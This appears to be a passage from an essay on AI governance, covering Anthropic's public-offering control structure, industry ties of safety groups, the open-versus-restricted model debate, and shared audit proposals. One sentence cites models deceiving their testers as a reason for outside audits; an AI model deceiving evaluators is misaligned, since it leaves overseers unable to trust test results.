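On October 26, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public under rules that would give the new shareholders almost no control. *Fortune* reported that a trust whose members may not directly hold the company's stock elects a majority of the board. A single share, held through the seven co-founders' holding company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. The vote lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

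For safety advocates, the structure has the advantage that shareholders who want quick profits can't force Anthropic to release a model its board considers dangerous. But the company still has to compete for customers, so the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe remains. The public also has to trust seven people and a few trustees to use their power well, which should trouble anyone who worries about a small group seizing control.

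A decolonial critic would add that nobody who mines the metals or labels the data for Anthropic's models has any formal say through this structure. Ordinary shareholders wouldn't represent those workers either. Giving away 80% of a fortune addresses inequality of wealth but leaves the founders' power over the company intact. A board seat for workers' representatives, or a regulator able to overrule the board, would do more to meet both complaints.

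### Money, access and open models

Many critics still distrust safety groups because of their industry ties. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in DeepMind, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research and that its fellowship program placed a staff member with a US senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy.

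Staff also move between safety organizations and companies. Korbak worked at Anthropic before OpenAI, Balesni helped found the evaluation group Apollo Research, and Wang led a team at Britain's AI safety institute between two periods at OpenAI. People who expect to work for a company may hesitate to offend it. But money doesn't always determine a group's position. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition that could hurt the industry one of its founders invested in.

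Safety advocates reply that influence requires access. METR couldn't have investigated the Hugging Face incident from public information, and Korbak and colleagues argue that people inside a company see its risks first. They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower development. But a company that grants access can withdraw it, as the three researchers fear OpenAI will do with METR. A law that guaranteed access would answer part of the critics' objection, because auditors would no longer depend on a company's goodwill.

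The two groups disagree more about access to the models. Critics such as Varshney want developers to publish their models so that communities can adapt them. Safety advocates answer that nobody can recall a published model or stop users from stripping out its safeguards. This leads critics to suspect that safety advocates want a few American companies to keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

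Neither restricting a dangerous model to one company nor publishing it solves every problem that its supporters care about. Restricting it makes theft and misuse less likely but leaves the company with more power. Publishing it weakens the company but doesn't stop the competitive pressure behind gradual disempowerment, since thousands of businesses could then replace their workers with it. Critics don't always favor openness, either. Te Hiku Media withholds its recordings so that the Māori community can control their use. Both sides could support an independent authority that decides which models are too dangerous to publish and supervises the companies that keep them.

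### Agreeing on measures but not on reasons

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that researchers focused on near-term and long-term AI problems cooperate through an "incompletely theorized agreement", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for cases where people accept the same rule for different reasons. A union might want outside audits because hiring software discriminates, while an AI safety group wants them because models deceive their testers. Both could support the same audit law without agreeing on which danger is worse.

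In 2023, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher made a related case for distinguishing the assessment of a particular risk from the politics of risk, such as who gains attention or money when others take the risk seriously. A critic could then reject a company's motives for warning about superintelligence and still examine whether the warning is true. Sætra and Danaher feared that without better discussion, governments might manage neither short-term nor long-term risks.

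These proposals have had little visible effect on research, where most collaborations still stay within one field. They describe recent campaigning much better, since the workers' letter and the declaration are incompletely theorized agreements in practice, although nothing suggests that the organizers got the idea from Stix and Maas.

Such agreements are easiest while the signers are only making demands. Suppose a government responds by hiring 50 AI inspectors. The union would send them to employers that use hiring software, the safety group to the laboratories that train the largest models, and a decolonial critic might send them to the contractors that supply the data. The law could reserve a share of inspections for each of the three, so that sudden alarm about one danger would not draw every inspector away from the other two.
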